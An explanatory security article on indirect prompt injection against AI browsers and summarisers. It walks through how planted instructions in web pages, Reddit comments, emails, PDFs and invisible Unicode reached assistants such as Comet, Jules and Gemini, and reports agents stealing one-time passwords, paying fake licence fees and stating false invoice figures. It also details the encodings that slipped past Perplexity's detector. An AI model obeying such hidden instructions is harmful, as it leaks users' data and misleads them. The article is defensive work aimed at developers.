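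The planted text in this exploit didn't mention Gmail or contain a request for private information. A filter for requests to read email would have found only a note about page layout. The dangerous part was in the redirect, which the assistant encountered after it had read the page. The final step also looked like reading, because the assistant only opened a web address.

Ordinary code could have interrupted this sequence. The browser could block fetches that redirect to a different site, or block text from one site from being put into an address on another. Both rules would break some legitimate pages, but a tester could verify them without relying on the model to behave consistently.

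A tester could easily misjudge two of the other exploits. In the security validator exploit, the attacker's server returned a verdict of "safe" with 98% confidence while it took the emails. In the user impersonation exploit, the first page only granted permission and sent the assistant to a second page, whose harmful instructions relied on that permission. A tester who checked each page separately could have passed both pages.

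### The exploit that needed its spelling mistakes

The auditors accidentally misspelled several words in the threatening version of the fragments exploit. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. They concluded that the exploit needed the typos to work.

They don't report how many times they ran each version, so chance may account for part of the difference. No one established the cause either. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned to recognise well-spelled examples of this kind of attack, which is how Ye and colleagues explain a similar gap in their own tests.

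If the auditors had proofread their payload first, they might have recorded a pass. Each payload in a fixed list tests only one string, and this result suggests that a tiny change can reverse the outcome. A popular list also becomes less useful over time, because vendors can train or filter against its exact contents. Testers should therefore vary each payload's spelling, layout and language, and report the result for the worst variant as well as the average.

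A tool can produce the variants. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) presents one that uses a language model to generate injections and tests them on an assistant inside a live browser. Using a real browser matters for attacks like the fragments exploit, which relies partly on a redirect.

### How much of the advice is sanitising

Trail of Bits makes five recommendations to companies that build AI into their products:

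1. Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and external content at separate levels of trust, with different validation rules.
3. Test regularly with a library of injection techniques, including attacks in several steps.
4. Give the assistant only the permissions its core function needs.
5. Treat input to the AI like other user input, with validation, sanitising and monitoring.

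Only the fifth mentions sanitising, which would have done little against these exploits because their payloads were ordinary sentences. A filter could have deleted the fake system and user labels from three of them, but the fake CAPTCHA and the simple fragments exploit had none.

If the developer separates levels of trust only inside the prompt, this amounts to marking the text, and the model may ignore the marks. Mapping and testing help a company find the flaw but don't repair it. Limiting the assistant's permissions, known as least privilege, would have helped most. If the assistant cannot open other sites while it summarises a page, it cannot reach Gmail, whatever instructions the page contains. The drawback is that this limit makes the assistant less useful to people who want one assistant for everything, which is more or less what an AI browser is meant to be.

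### A reader's comment was enough

The auditors had full control of their test pages. Three months later, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that an attacker could carry out an attack using only a comment on someone else's website. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing similar abilities for its own assistant, so they have an interest in the result, but they published a demonstration of the attack with their account.

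They put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. A user then opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. The assistant did the rest without further input:

- It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address.
- It began a new login with that address, using a variant of the site's name that the browser treats as a different domain. The existing login therefore did not apply, and Perplexity emailed a one-time password.
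- It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
- It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the password.

The attacker could then take over the account by reading Reddit. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents code on one website from reading another's data. It offered no protection here because the assistant opened each site with the user's privileges.

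Chaikin and Sahib trace the flaw to Comet sending part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They propose four measures, none of which deletes anything from the page. The browser would separate page content from the user's request, check the model's planned actions against that request, ask the user before sensitive actions, and keep the assistant's powerful mode apart from everyday browsing.

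### A fix, a failed retest and another report

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and made a first fix, but a retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. A final test on 13 August indicated that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, so Brave added a note to its article and reported the problem again.

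Perplexity disagreed, maintaining that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Both sides may have been right about what they tested, because a company can block the attack described in a report while a similar one still works. This may also reconcile Brave's finding with the statement by Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, that the April audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not describe a retest of its five exploits.

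The value of a retest depends on the kind of repair. If Perplexity had blocked the assistant from opening logged-in sites during a summary, a tester could order it to open one and see whether the browser refused. If Perplexity instead trained the model to resist attacks, or added a filter, a tester can try only some of the possible wordings, and a clean result covers only those. Chaikin and Sahib don't say which kind of repair they were testing, how many attempts they made on 13 August, or what they changed afterwards. An outsider also can't keep the system fixed between tests, because Perplexity hosts the agent sessions on its own servers and could alter the assistant without anyone installing an update.

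For the digest service, the auditor should write the retest variants before seeing the developer's fix and keep some private. If every variant fails, "no success in 300 runs with these 50 variants" is a more accurate entry in the report than "fixed".

Researchers kept finding other ways to attack Comet. In October 2025, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden prompts that could make the browser display phishing links. Perplexity later reassessed the report and raised its classification. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) reports an attack called CometJacking, in which researchers at LayerX used a link parameter to instruct the assistant to consult its memory and connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of searching the web. A defence that inspected only the text of web pages would have missed this attack because the instructions were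 in the link.

### Perplexity's detector

Perplexity's more general response was a screening system. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Perplexity, describe the system's design and a public benchmark for testing it.

The developers first flag every tool that can return text from outside, including those that read emails, calendars and uploaded files. When the assistant uses a flagged tool, the system scans the raw result rather than another model's summary of it, since a payload may have influenced the summary. (A developer who added screening to the digest service should likewise scan the article rather than its three-sentence summary.) The detector divides long pages into chunks and blocks the whole page if it judges any chunk malicious. The assistant then receives a notice in place of the page. The notice omits the details of the attack so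 that the assistant can't obey them and the attacker can't learn from them.

To build the benchmark, the researchers used 100,000 anonymised tool results from a working browser agent to construct 14,719 realistic pages, about half of them with synthetic attacks. They reserved 3,680 pages for testing. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to pages with and without attacks. Without these features, their detectors had memorised the vocabulary of attacks. Across more than 20 detection models, average accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with none of the features to 81.2% on pages with three.

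Perplexity's detector is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. On the test pages it reached:

- a precision of 0.978, meaning that 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained attacks
- a recall of 0.841, meaning that it caught 84.1% of the attacks
- an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.904

The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.863 and took 23 to 36 seconds per page, depending on its settings. Perplexity's detector took less than a second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would equal or beat the detector after the same fine-tuning.

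With a recall of 0.841, the detector missed about one attack in six, and these were kinds of attack it had trained on. Its F1 score fell to 0.863 when the researchers withheld some types of attack from training, and to 0.788 when they withheld attacks placed in certain parts of a page. The detector also doesn't read images, and because it judges each chunk separately, it can miss an attack whose parts are harmless until combined.

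The detector's precision would be much lower on the open web, because few pages there contain attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags about 1% of clean pages. If one page in 100,000 has a planted instruction, as in the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a browser that screened 100,000 pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most one attack. The pages that people show to an assistant may contain more attacks than a random sample, but probably not enough to make most alarms genuine.

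Perplexity called the detector "one layer in a broader defence approach", according to TechDefused. Evoke Security (2025) lists another layer, in which Comet asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email, changing the calendar or placing an order. The fragments exploit involved none of those actions. Confirmation would have stopped it only if Comet also treated opening a web address as sensitive, and users would soon tire of confirming that.

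### The detector under outside and later tests

In December 2025 the security company Lasso tested the detector with attacks disguised by encoding and wrapped in HTML. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) report in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* that the detector marked 36% of the attempts as safe. The most effective disguises included pig Latin, the NATO spelling alphabet and Base32, a way of writing data with a small set of letters and digits.

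Lasso, which sells protection against such attacks, deliberately tested the detector with no assistant behind it and counted every attempt that passed the detector as a success. A real attack also needs an assistant that decodes the disguised text and obeys it. The 36% is therefore the detector's miss rate for one set of disguises, not an attack success rate for Comet.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the benchmark with real attacks. The benchmark now has 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether the injection is present. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live web page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 keep synthetic attacks from the first version. News sites and blogs are the largest category, with 12,025 pairs. More than half of the injections are in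 an ordinary paragraph or a block of user-written content, the two places from which text is most likely to reach the digest service.

Only 17 of the pairs use encoding as the main form of attack, but this doesn't show that Lasso's disguises are rare in practice. The researchers found the live injections with a classifier and 25 search patterns, so any injection disguised well enough to escape both is missing from the collection, unless it happened to be on a page already under suspicion.

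The new benchmark includes a much smaller text detector, with 0.8 billion parameters. On HTML, it reached an F1 score of 98.29 out of 100 and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On Markdown, a plainer format closer to what the digest service's extractor produces, its score fell to 93.26 and it wrongly flagged 7.40%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models by F1 score, wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of clean pages. Raising the small detector's threshold brings false alarms on Markdown below 1% but lowers the F1 score to 90.58.

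Chen and colleagues also counted 11,035 cases, across 15 models, in which a model followed an injection during a task. In 74% of these cases, the same model had flagged the same page as an attack when asked only to classify it. This is a reason to screen pages in a separate step, since a model may follow an injection while summarising a page even if it can recognise the attack.

They then let an attacking system rewrite each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections had succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent, so testing with these alone would have made every agent look nearly safe. After the rewriting, the rates ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

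Finally, they put the small detector in front of one of the weaker agents, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. It reduced the success rate of the rewritten injections after 64 attempts only from 93.55% to 84.18%, and the agent's success on clean tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. The detector helped more when the attacker made fewer attempts. After eight, the attack success rate was 60% with it and 79% without. It helped least against attacks meant only to change the agent's answer, the kind that would put a false sentence in a news digest, and 91% of those still succeeded.

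## Text hidden in web pages, emails and PDFs

Someone who opens the bridge story in a browser sees a headline, a photograph and a few paragraphs. The digest service reads the file behind that page, which can contain a lot of text that the browser never displays. An attacker who can edit the file can put instructions there without the newspaper's readers noticing. Sanitising is most likely to work against hidden payloads because ordinary code can find and delete much of this text.

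### Text that a browser does not display

A web page's HTML comes with rules in a second language, CSS, which set the colour, size and position of each element and can tell the browser not to draw it at all. The browser applies these rules, runs the page's scripts and draws the result. A program that only parses the HTML does none of this, and it may pick up text from several places that readers don't see:

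- Comments are notes that developers leave for each other, and browsers skip them.
- Metadata describes the page to search engines and social networks. It includes the page description and, on many sites, a block of JSON-LD, a structured format that lists facts such as the headline, author and publisher.
- Attributes are values attached to a tag. The alt text of an image, which screen readers read aloud to blind users, is an attribute.
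- Styled text is ordinary text that a CSS rule makes invisible. The rule `display:none` removes an element from the page altogether. Other rules make text transparent, shrink it to nothing, colour it white on a white background or move it thousands of pixels off the left edge of the screen.

HTML emails have the same hiding places. PDFs have their own, because the text that software extracts from a PDF need not match the text on the page. (Invisible characters inside otherwise visible text are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

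Most of these features have legitimate uses. News sites fold long passages behind a button, and newsletters hide a line of preview text for the inbox. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched for hidden text in the READMEs, or front-page descriptions, of the two million most-starred projects on GitHub, and most of what it found was benign. Only 107 findings addressed AI systems, and 105 of those were in HTML comments. Hidden text therefore isn't proof of an attack, but a developer can often delete it without losing anything a reader would miss.

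An attacker can hide injected text in several ways on the same page. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injection attempts. The attacker had labelled the methods in the code as numbered layers. Every attempt was meant to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement, so the attack could succeed if a filter missed just one. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer.

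### The experiment on 280 pages

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested whether hidden text changes a model's summary. They wrote pages that resembled blogs, news articles, product listings and other common types, and made a clean version of each page and a version containing an instruction hidden by one of eight techniques, picked at random. The paper gives the total as 282 pages, but its results table covers 140 injected pages per model, which makes 280 with their clean versions.

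The researchers published the pages on the web and loaded each one with Playwright, a tool that operates a browser from a script. They saved each page's full HTML and the text the browser displayed, then gave both to the models with a standard request for a one-paragraph summary.

Verma and Yadav judged success by reading the summaries for signs that the hidden instruction had worked as intended. In one case, they hid an instruction to talk like a pirate in the metadata of a page of customer reviews. The summary was neutral for the clean version and in pirate speech for the injected one. By this test, the hidden instruction succeeded on 41 of 140 pages (29.3%) with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and on 22 of 140 (15.7%) with Google's Gemma 9B IT. Both are older open models, from 2025 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

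| Hiding technique | Successes, Llama 4 Scout | Successes, Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Page description in the metadata | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Script element | 2 | 0 |
| `display:none`, alt text, screen-reader label, encoded attribute | 0 | 0 |

Transparent text succeeded 19 times across the two models, while text under `display:none` never succeeded, although both appear in the HTML as ordinary sentences. This may be because of how Verma and Yadav collected the displayed text. The usual browser function for this leaves out anything under `display:none` but keeps transparent text. If they used it, the models received each transparent payload twice, and the second copy looked like any other sentence on the page. The models may have ignored the other payloads partly because the surrounding HTML showed that they were hidden. Stripping the tags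 would remove that clue, so `display:none` payloads could succeed more often against a service that cleans its text than they did here.

The experiment also used two automatic scores to compare summaries of the clean and injected versions. The score that compares meaning had almost the same average for both models (0.698 for Llama and 0.695 for Gemma), even though the attack succeeded nearly twice as often on Llama, so it evidently does not measure injection. Two summaries of the same clean page also differ, and without measuring that difference, an auditor cannot tell how much of the change came from the payload. Auditors should search for a marker word instead.

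Verma and Yadav conclude that conventional sanitising is insufficient, but they didn't test it, since every model received the raw HTML. Their counts suggest that sanitising would have helped a lot, because stripping comments, scripts and metadata would have removed the payloads behind 31 of the 41 successes on Llama and 13 of the 22 on Gemma.

The digest service would not get the full benefit. Its extractor discards comments and scripts, but line 5 of the listing collects the page description, the hiding place that worked most often on Llama, and line 6 puts it in the prompt. The developer should delete `art.description` from line 6, because a model given the whole article doesn't need a description of it.

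### An email with two different invoices

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint tried the same kind of attack on email. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a small Outlook add-in that joined an email's headers and body into one string, sent it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and displayed the summary. The system prompt contained only a request for a summary. Gibney deliberately left out every recommended safeguard and calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system.

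The email contained a paragraph in white text with a font size of zero. The hidden text described the visible message as an outdated draft, gave a different date and invoice amount, and included an instruction to the summariser not to mention any of this. In Outlook, the injected and clean emails looked the same except for extra white space above the sign-off. The model received 1,009 characters, but a reader could see only 537 of them.

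Forcepoint wrote down its criteria for success before running the test. In all ten runs with the injected email, the summary gave the false date and an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. It never included the real deadline or the name of the person in the visible text. The summary was correct in all ten runs with the clean email. None of the summaries of the injected email showed that it contained two versions of the facts, so a busy reader would have had no reason to check.

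All ten runs succeeded, but they were not independent. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so ten runs on the same email provide little more evidence than one. The test shows that this payload works on this pipeline, but not how often another payload would work. It also doesn't show how much hiding the instruction contributed, because Forcepoint didn't try the same instruction in visible text.

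A developer can't assume that an email will lose its hidden text on the way to the inbox. When someone pastes hidden text into Outlook's editor, Outlook removes the styling that hides it, except for white text on a white background. But an attacker can avoid the editor by sending the email from a script, and in this test neither the mail servers nor the receiving program removed the styling.

### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

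A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page, along with text that software can extract for searching, copying or reading aloud. For *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two algebra quizzes that looked identical when displayed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second quiz's extractable text also contained a sixth problem, a demand that any AI solver identify its maker and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard gave each file to the assistants Claude and Codex in fresh sessions and asked for a complete answer sheet.

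Claude and Codex added nothing when given the ordinary quiz. When given the altered version, both correctly solved the hidden sixth problem, but neither visibly followed the other hidden instructions. Claude noted that the problem was not on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions, but it still solved the problem.

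The test used only one run per assistant and quiz, so it gives no failure rate. The assistants rejected text obviously addressed to an AI but accepted text that belonged on a quiz. This pattern is still plausible, because Trail of Bits similarly found that commands worked well on Comet when they looked like part of the job. In the bridge story, the equivalent would be a hidden paragraph reporting that a second bridge had closed. It contains no instruction for a model or a filter to recognise, and a summariser that received it would probably report both closures.

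### Six instructions on a page about bins

For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections in September 2026 with six instructions for AI readers. Five were hidden in different ways and the sixth was a visible note. The instructions included running a command, emailing configuration files to an outside address, and claiming that a £52 subscription was free.

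A text extractor removed two of the six instructions, the ones in the comment and the alt text, because it drops whatever isn't page text. Saxton explains that an extractor keeps the text between the tags and doesn't apply the CSS, so it keeps white text and the words in a one-pixel element. The other four instructions reached the model looking no different from the collection days.

The table compares plain tag stripping with four more thorough methods. Saxton tested only the first column of results. The other columns follow from how each method works, and individual tools will differ.

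| Where the instruction was | Tag stripping | Main-text extractor | Removal by style rules | Text displayed by a browser | Screenshot read by OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Block under `display:none` | Survives | Survives if it is inside the article | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| White text on white | Survives | Survives if it is inside the article | Removed only if a rule compares the two colours | Survives | Removed |
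| Alt text of an image | Removed | Usually removed | Removed | Removed | Removed unless the image fails to load |
| One-pixel element | Survives | Survives in some tools if it is inside the article | Removed if a rule covers size | Survives | Removed |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Survives | Survives if it is inside the article | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Tag stripping is less dependable than the first column suggests. Some developers do it with a search pattern that deletes everything from an opening angle bracket to the next closing one. If a comment contains a closing bracket, the pattern stops there and leaves the rest of the comment in the text. A proper HTML parser doesn't have this problem. Programs that convert pages to Markdown often keep alt text, because Markdown has a place for it.

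A main-text extractor, such as `extractArticle` in the digest service, removes any payload outside the article, hidden or not, but does little to remove one placed between the article's paragraphs. Some of these tools also skip an element if its own tag marks it as hidden, but they seldom check whether a separate stylesheet hides it.

Programs that extract text from web pages have practical reasons for ignoring stylesheets. An element's appearance may depend on rules from several files, the elements around it, the width of the window and scripts that run after the page loads. To find out whether a sentence is visible, a program has to do most of what a browser does. Checking for a list of suspicious styles is simpler and works well on obvious cases, such as `display:none` in the element's own tag, but an attacker can get around it with any hiding method that isn't on the list, such as pale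 grey text on a white background or a picture placed over the words.

All three of Saxton's agent set-ups answered the question about the bins correctly, listed the four surviving instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none of them. This was one informal test on a home system, and the next page will have different wording, so Saxton relies on a small program outside the model rather than on this result. Once an agent has read a web page, the program blocks any action that writes, sends or runs something.

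### What rendering costs and what it lets through

Gibney's first recommendation is to extract the text that the user sees. This requires rendering the page, which means loading it in a real browser and reading the result. The table shows two ways to do this, with different results. Developers can ask the browser for the displayed text, which is simple, but the transparent payloads in Verma and Yadav's experiment suggest that this still includes some text no person can see. Or they can take a screenshot and extract the words with OCR (optical character recognition), which recovers roughly what a person would read.

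A service can filter out hidden text by rendering the page in a browser and keeping only the visible text, or by running OCR on a screenshot. Both methods take far longer than parsing a file, because the browser also has to load stylesheets, scripts and images. The service must run untrusted scripts, so it should isolate the browser from the company's internal network. A screenshot may show a cookie notice instead of the article, and OCR may misread numbers. Rendering also removes legitimate text that isn't visible at the time, such as the second half of an article behind a "read more" button.

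Rendering a page can add a payload. On the scam page that Unit 42 examined, a script decoded instructions inside the browser and inserted them off-screen, after a delay meant to outlast security scans. A program that only fetched the HTML would not have received those instructions in readable form, but one that asked a browser for the displayed text might have, because that text can include words positioned off-screen. The script also drew text onto a canvas, an area of the page made of pixels, where only a program that used OCR could read it.

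An auditor can render a page separately and compare it with what the service extracted, provided the server sends both of them the same page. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, found that CNN's server refused a request from Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. An attacker's server could also treat AI systems differently and show the payload only to them. The service should therefore fetch the page once and save everything it received, so that the auditor can examine the same copy.

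Even perfect rendering keeps everything a person can see. Every method in the table keeps the visible note on Saxton's page, and would keep an instruction printed in a photograph if the service used OCR. Reader comments also remain. Most newspapers don't let readers add CSS to their comments, so an attacker with only a reader account would have to write the payload in plain view, much as Brave's researchers did on Reddit with only a spoiler tag covering it. The audit finding on the digest service concerned this kind of attacker, and its fix, excluding the comment section, doesn't depend on checking CSS.

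Visible instructions aren't always hostile. Unit 42's report opens with a notice to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. A rule that deleted or rejected all text addressed to AI readers would catch that notice along with the attacks.

### What is on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for phrases from known injections, used the Gemini model to flag those that were out of place on their page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

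Many of the genuine finds were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the page alone. Some website owners only wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. Google also found a small number of instructions to steal data and several to delete files. It judged these crude and thought the file-deletion example was unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

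Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The search also covered few social media sites and could find only phrases similar to those on its list. The rise is reasonable evidence that interest is growing, but is little help in estimating how many attacks exist.

The same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live pages with planted instructions. One page contains steps for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another contains a request for an API key, the password a program uses to access a service. A third contains a request to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" repeatedly. Sewani presents all ten as evidence that attackers are actively using this technique. The request about cows fits better with Google's view that most people who plant such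 instructions are experimenting or joking, and Sewani reports no case in which a payload worked on an assistant.

The hiding places matter more to a developer than the motives. Four of the ten payloads were in HTML comments, one was in metadata, four were in text that CSS made invisible, and one was in plain view. Unit 42 gives a similar breakdown for the injections that its own monitoring detected, which makes it possible to estimate what each method of cleaning would leave:

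| Method | Left of Forcepoint's ten | Left of Unit 42's detections |
|---|---|---|
| Tag stripping | 5 | At least 70% |
| Text displayed by a browser | 3 | At least 53% |
| Screenshot read by OCR | 1 | At least 38% |

These figures come from applying the behaviour in the earlier table to the published hiding places, and nobody has measured them. The Unit 42 figures are minimums because about a tenth of its detections fall into a category called "others". One site appears on both companies' lists, so the two columns overlap slightly.

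The sources disagree most about visible text. Unit 42 found that it was the most common method, with 37.8% of detections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which started from 9,681 archived pages with injections, found that about 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata. Among the injections embedded in the pages' HTML, 5.1% were visible and CSS hid 58.6%, while most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers loaded the page. The gap may be partly because Unit 42 sells security products and draws on its own monitoring, whereas the study used a general archive. Stripping tags and rendering would remove nearly all the planted text if the study's figures are closer to what the digest service would meet, but would leave more than a third if Unit 42's are closer.

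Neither breakdown describes attackers who know that a service renders its pages. Attackers lose little by hiding text today, because so many programs read the raw HTML. If rendering became common, they could move the same instructions into visible footers, where few people look. Unit 42 has already found two examples of this, one on a page that imitated a betting site.

### Two campaigns tested on 26 models

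Newer models have also faced payloads from real attacks. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report, examines two campaigns by criminals who pushed their pages up the search rankings so that AI agents would find them.

The first campaign used a page that looked like documentation for a Python library. Off-screen text and a block of JSON-LD both claimed that a developer had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The security company Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in an isolated environment. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

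Removing hidden text would have weakened this attack without ending it, because the page displayed the same payment options to human visitors. The JSON-LD is a particular problem for news software because news sites use the same format for an article's headline and author. Some extractors take these details from the JSON-LD rather than the page text, since it is easier to parse. Whoever maintains `extractArticle` should check whether it takes any of its four fields from JSON-LD.

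The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The page had hidden text for AI systems near the bottom, stating that the fake site was authoritative and should rank first. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake when the real DeBank site was among the supplied pages. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared with other sources but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

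Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so the 22 models that didn't pay may have been tested only once. The effect of context is more useful to a developer than the number of models. The digest service summarises each article on its own, so its model has nothing to check a false claim against.

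## Invisible Unicode characters

A reader who can't use CSS to hide text in a comment on an article can still paste in invisible Unicode characters. These characters are part of the text itself, so the extractor keeps them and a check for suspicious styles doesn't detect them.

Some publishing software removes invisible Unicode characters, and WordPress appears to, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), but the developer can't rely on this. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) hid instructions in homework assignments to catch students who paste them into a chatbot. The hidden text survived Word, Google Docs, PDF, Slack, Gmail and Outlook, but not posts on X.

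### Characters that draw nothing

Unicode, the standard for storing text in nearly all the world's scripts, gives each character a number called a code point. Capital A is U+0041, with the number written in hexadecimal (base 16). Some code points have no visible shape and only control how software draws the characters next to them. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) merges several emoji into one picture. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps apart two letters that a script would otherwise connect. The 256 variation selectors set which version of the preceding character appears, such as a plain heart or a coloured one.

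The tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, are an invisible copy of ASCII, the 128-character set for basic English text. Unicode created them to label the language of a text but later abandoned the idea, according to TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*. Each tag character's number is the corresponding ASCII number plus hexadecimal E0000. Capital A becomes U+E0041, and Aiersilan and colleagues' example, "Hi!", becomes U+E0048, U+E0069, U+E0021.

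These characters don't appear on a screen, but a tokeniser still processes them because it works on the stored data. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web pages, the invisible A is the four bytes F3 A0 81 81 and the invisible B is F3 A0 81 82. Many tokenisers break rare characters into bytes, so the model receives a pattern that follows the order of the alphabet. Models probably learned to read the tag characters from this pattern, without anyone intending it.

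### Whose job it is to remove them

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, demonstrated the technique against ChatGPT on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. The technique became known as ASCII smuggling. Later that year, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker use the same characters to hide stolen data in a link. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* records that the researcher who reported the flaw had advised Microsoft not to interpret or display the characters.

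Google received a report about invisible text in Gemini prompts on 22 February 2024 and accepted it as a valid bug. The models of the time were not very good at following the hidden instructions, but Gemini 2.5 often followed them. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* demonstrated the consequences with Jules, Google's coding agent. A GitHub issue contained a visible request for a comment in some code and an invisible request for an extra function and a test run. Jules wrote the function and ran it.

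The security company FireTail then tested six chatbots and found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resistant, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google declined to fix Gemini and classed the attack as social engineering, which made it the user's responsibility.

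*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation with text hidden in invisible Unicode characters. The user saw the title "Meeting." while Gemini read out "Meeting. It is optional." The hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link, and Gemini read the event even if the user had not accepted the invitation.

Google's label fits part of this case, since a false organiser does no damage until somebody trusts the name. But a careful user has nothing to be careful about if the calendar shows only the harmless half of the title. The label fits Jules even less well, because there the agent ran the attacker's code itself. (Some of the press coverage muddied the argument. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes the technique as white text in a font of size zero,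 which calls for a different repair.)

Embrace The Red argues that vendors should fix the problem because an unfiltered model exposes every application built on it. This seems right for tag characters, which a vendor could drop and lose little more than three flag emoji. The argument is weaker for zero-width characters, because a vendor can't easily tell whether one belongs to a Persian word or a payload, whereas a developer knows which languages the program handles. In any case, the developer of the digest service shouldn't wait for vendors to fix it.

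### Which models read the hidden text

In August 2026 Aiersilan and colleagues gave current models a homework assignment containing a request, hidden in invisible Unicode characters, to end the reply with a fixed code word. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each produced the code word in all six of their trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI removing the characters before the text reaches the model. Claude Opus 5 read the request, didn't act on it and warned the user about it.

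The researchers tested those last two models through their chat products and don't say how many times. The digest service uses an API (the interface for programs), and a vendor may filter only its chat product, so a good result in ChatGPT doesn't show that the same model is safe in the digest service.

The researchers also added a visible instruction to include no preamble and no closing line. Gemini 3.6 Flash then left out the code word every time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced it in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. The digest service's request for three neutral sentences is the same sort of instruction, and it shares a single user message with the article, much as the visible and hidden requests shared one in this test.

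Results for older Claude models conflict. FireTail called Claude resistant in 2025, while Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude 3 to 4 as obeying hidden text every time, based partly on other people's disclosures. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) collected 8,308 replies from five OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that at most 1.1% followed the hidden text when the model had neither tools nor a hint.

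In Graves's test, the hidden text contained a wrong answer to a trivia question, and a reply counted only if it gave that answer and not the right one. In the homework test, a model could add the code word and still do the homework. The digest service is exposed to both kinds of payload, since hidden text could either add a sentence to the summary or replace the summary. Adding a sentence is probably easier.

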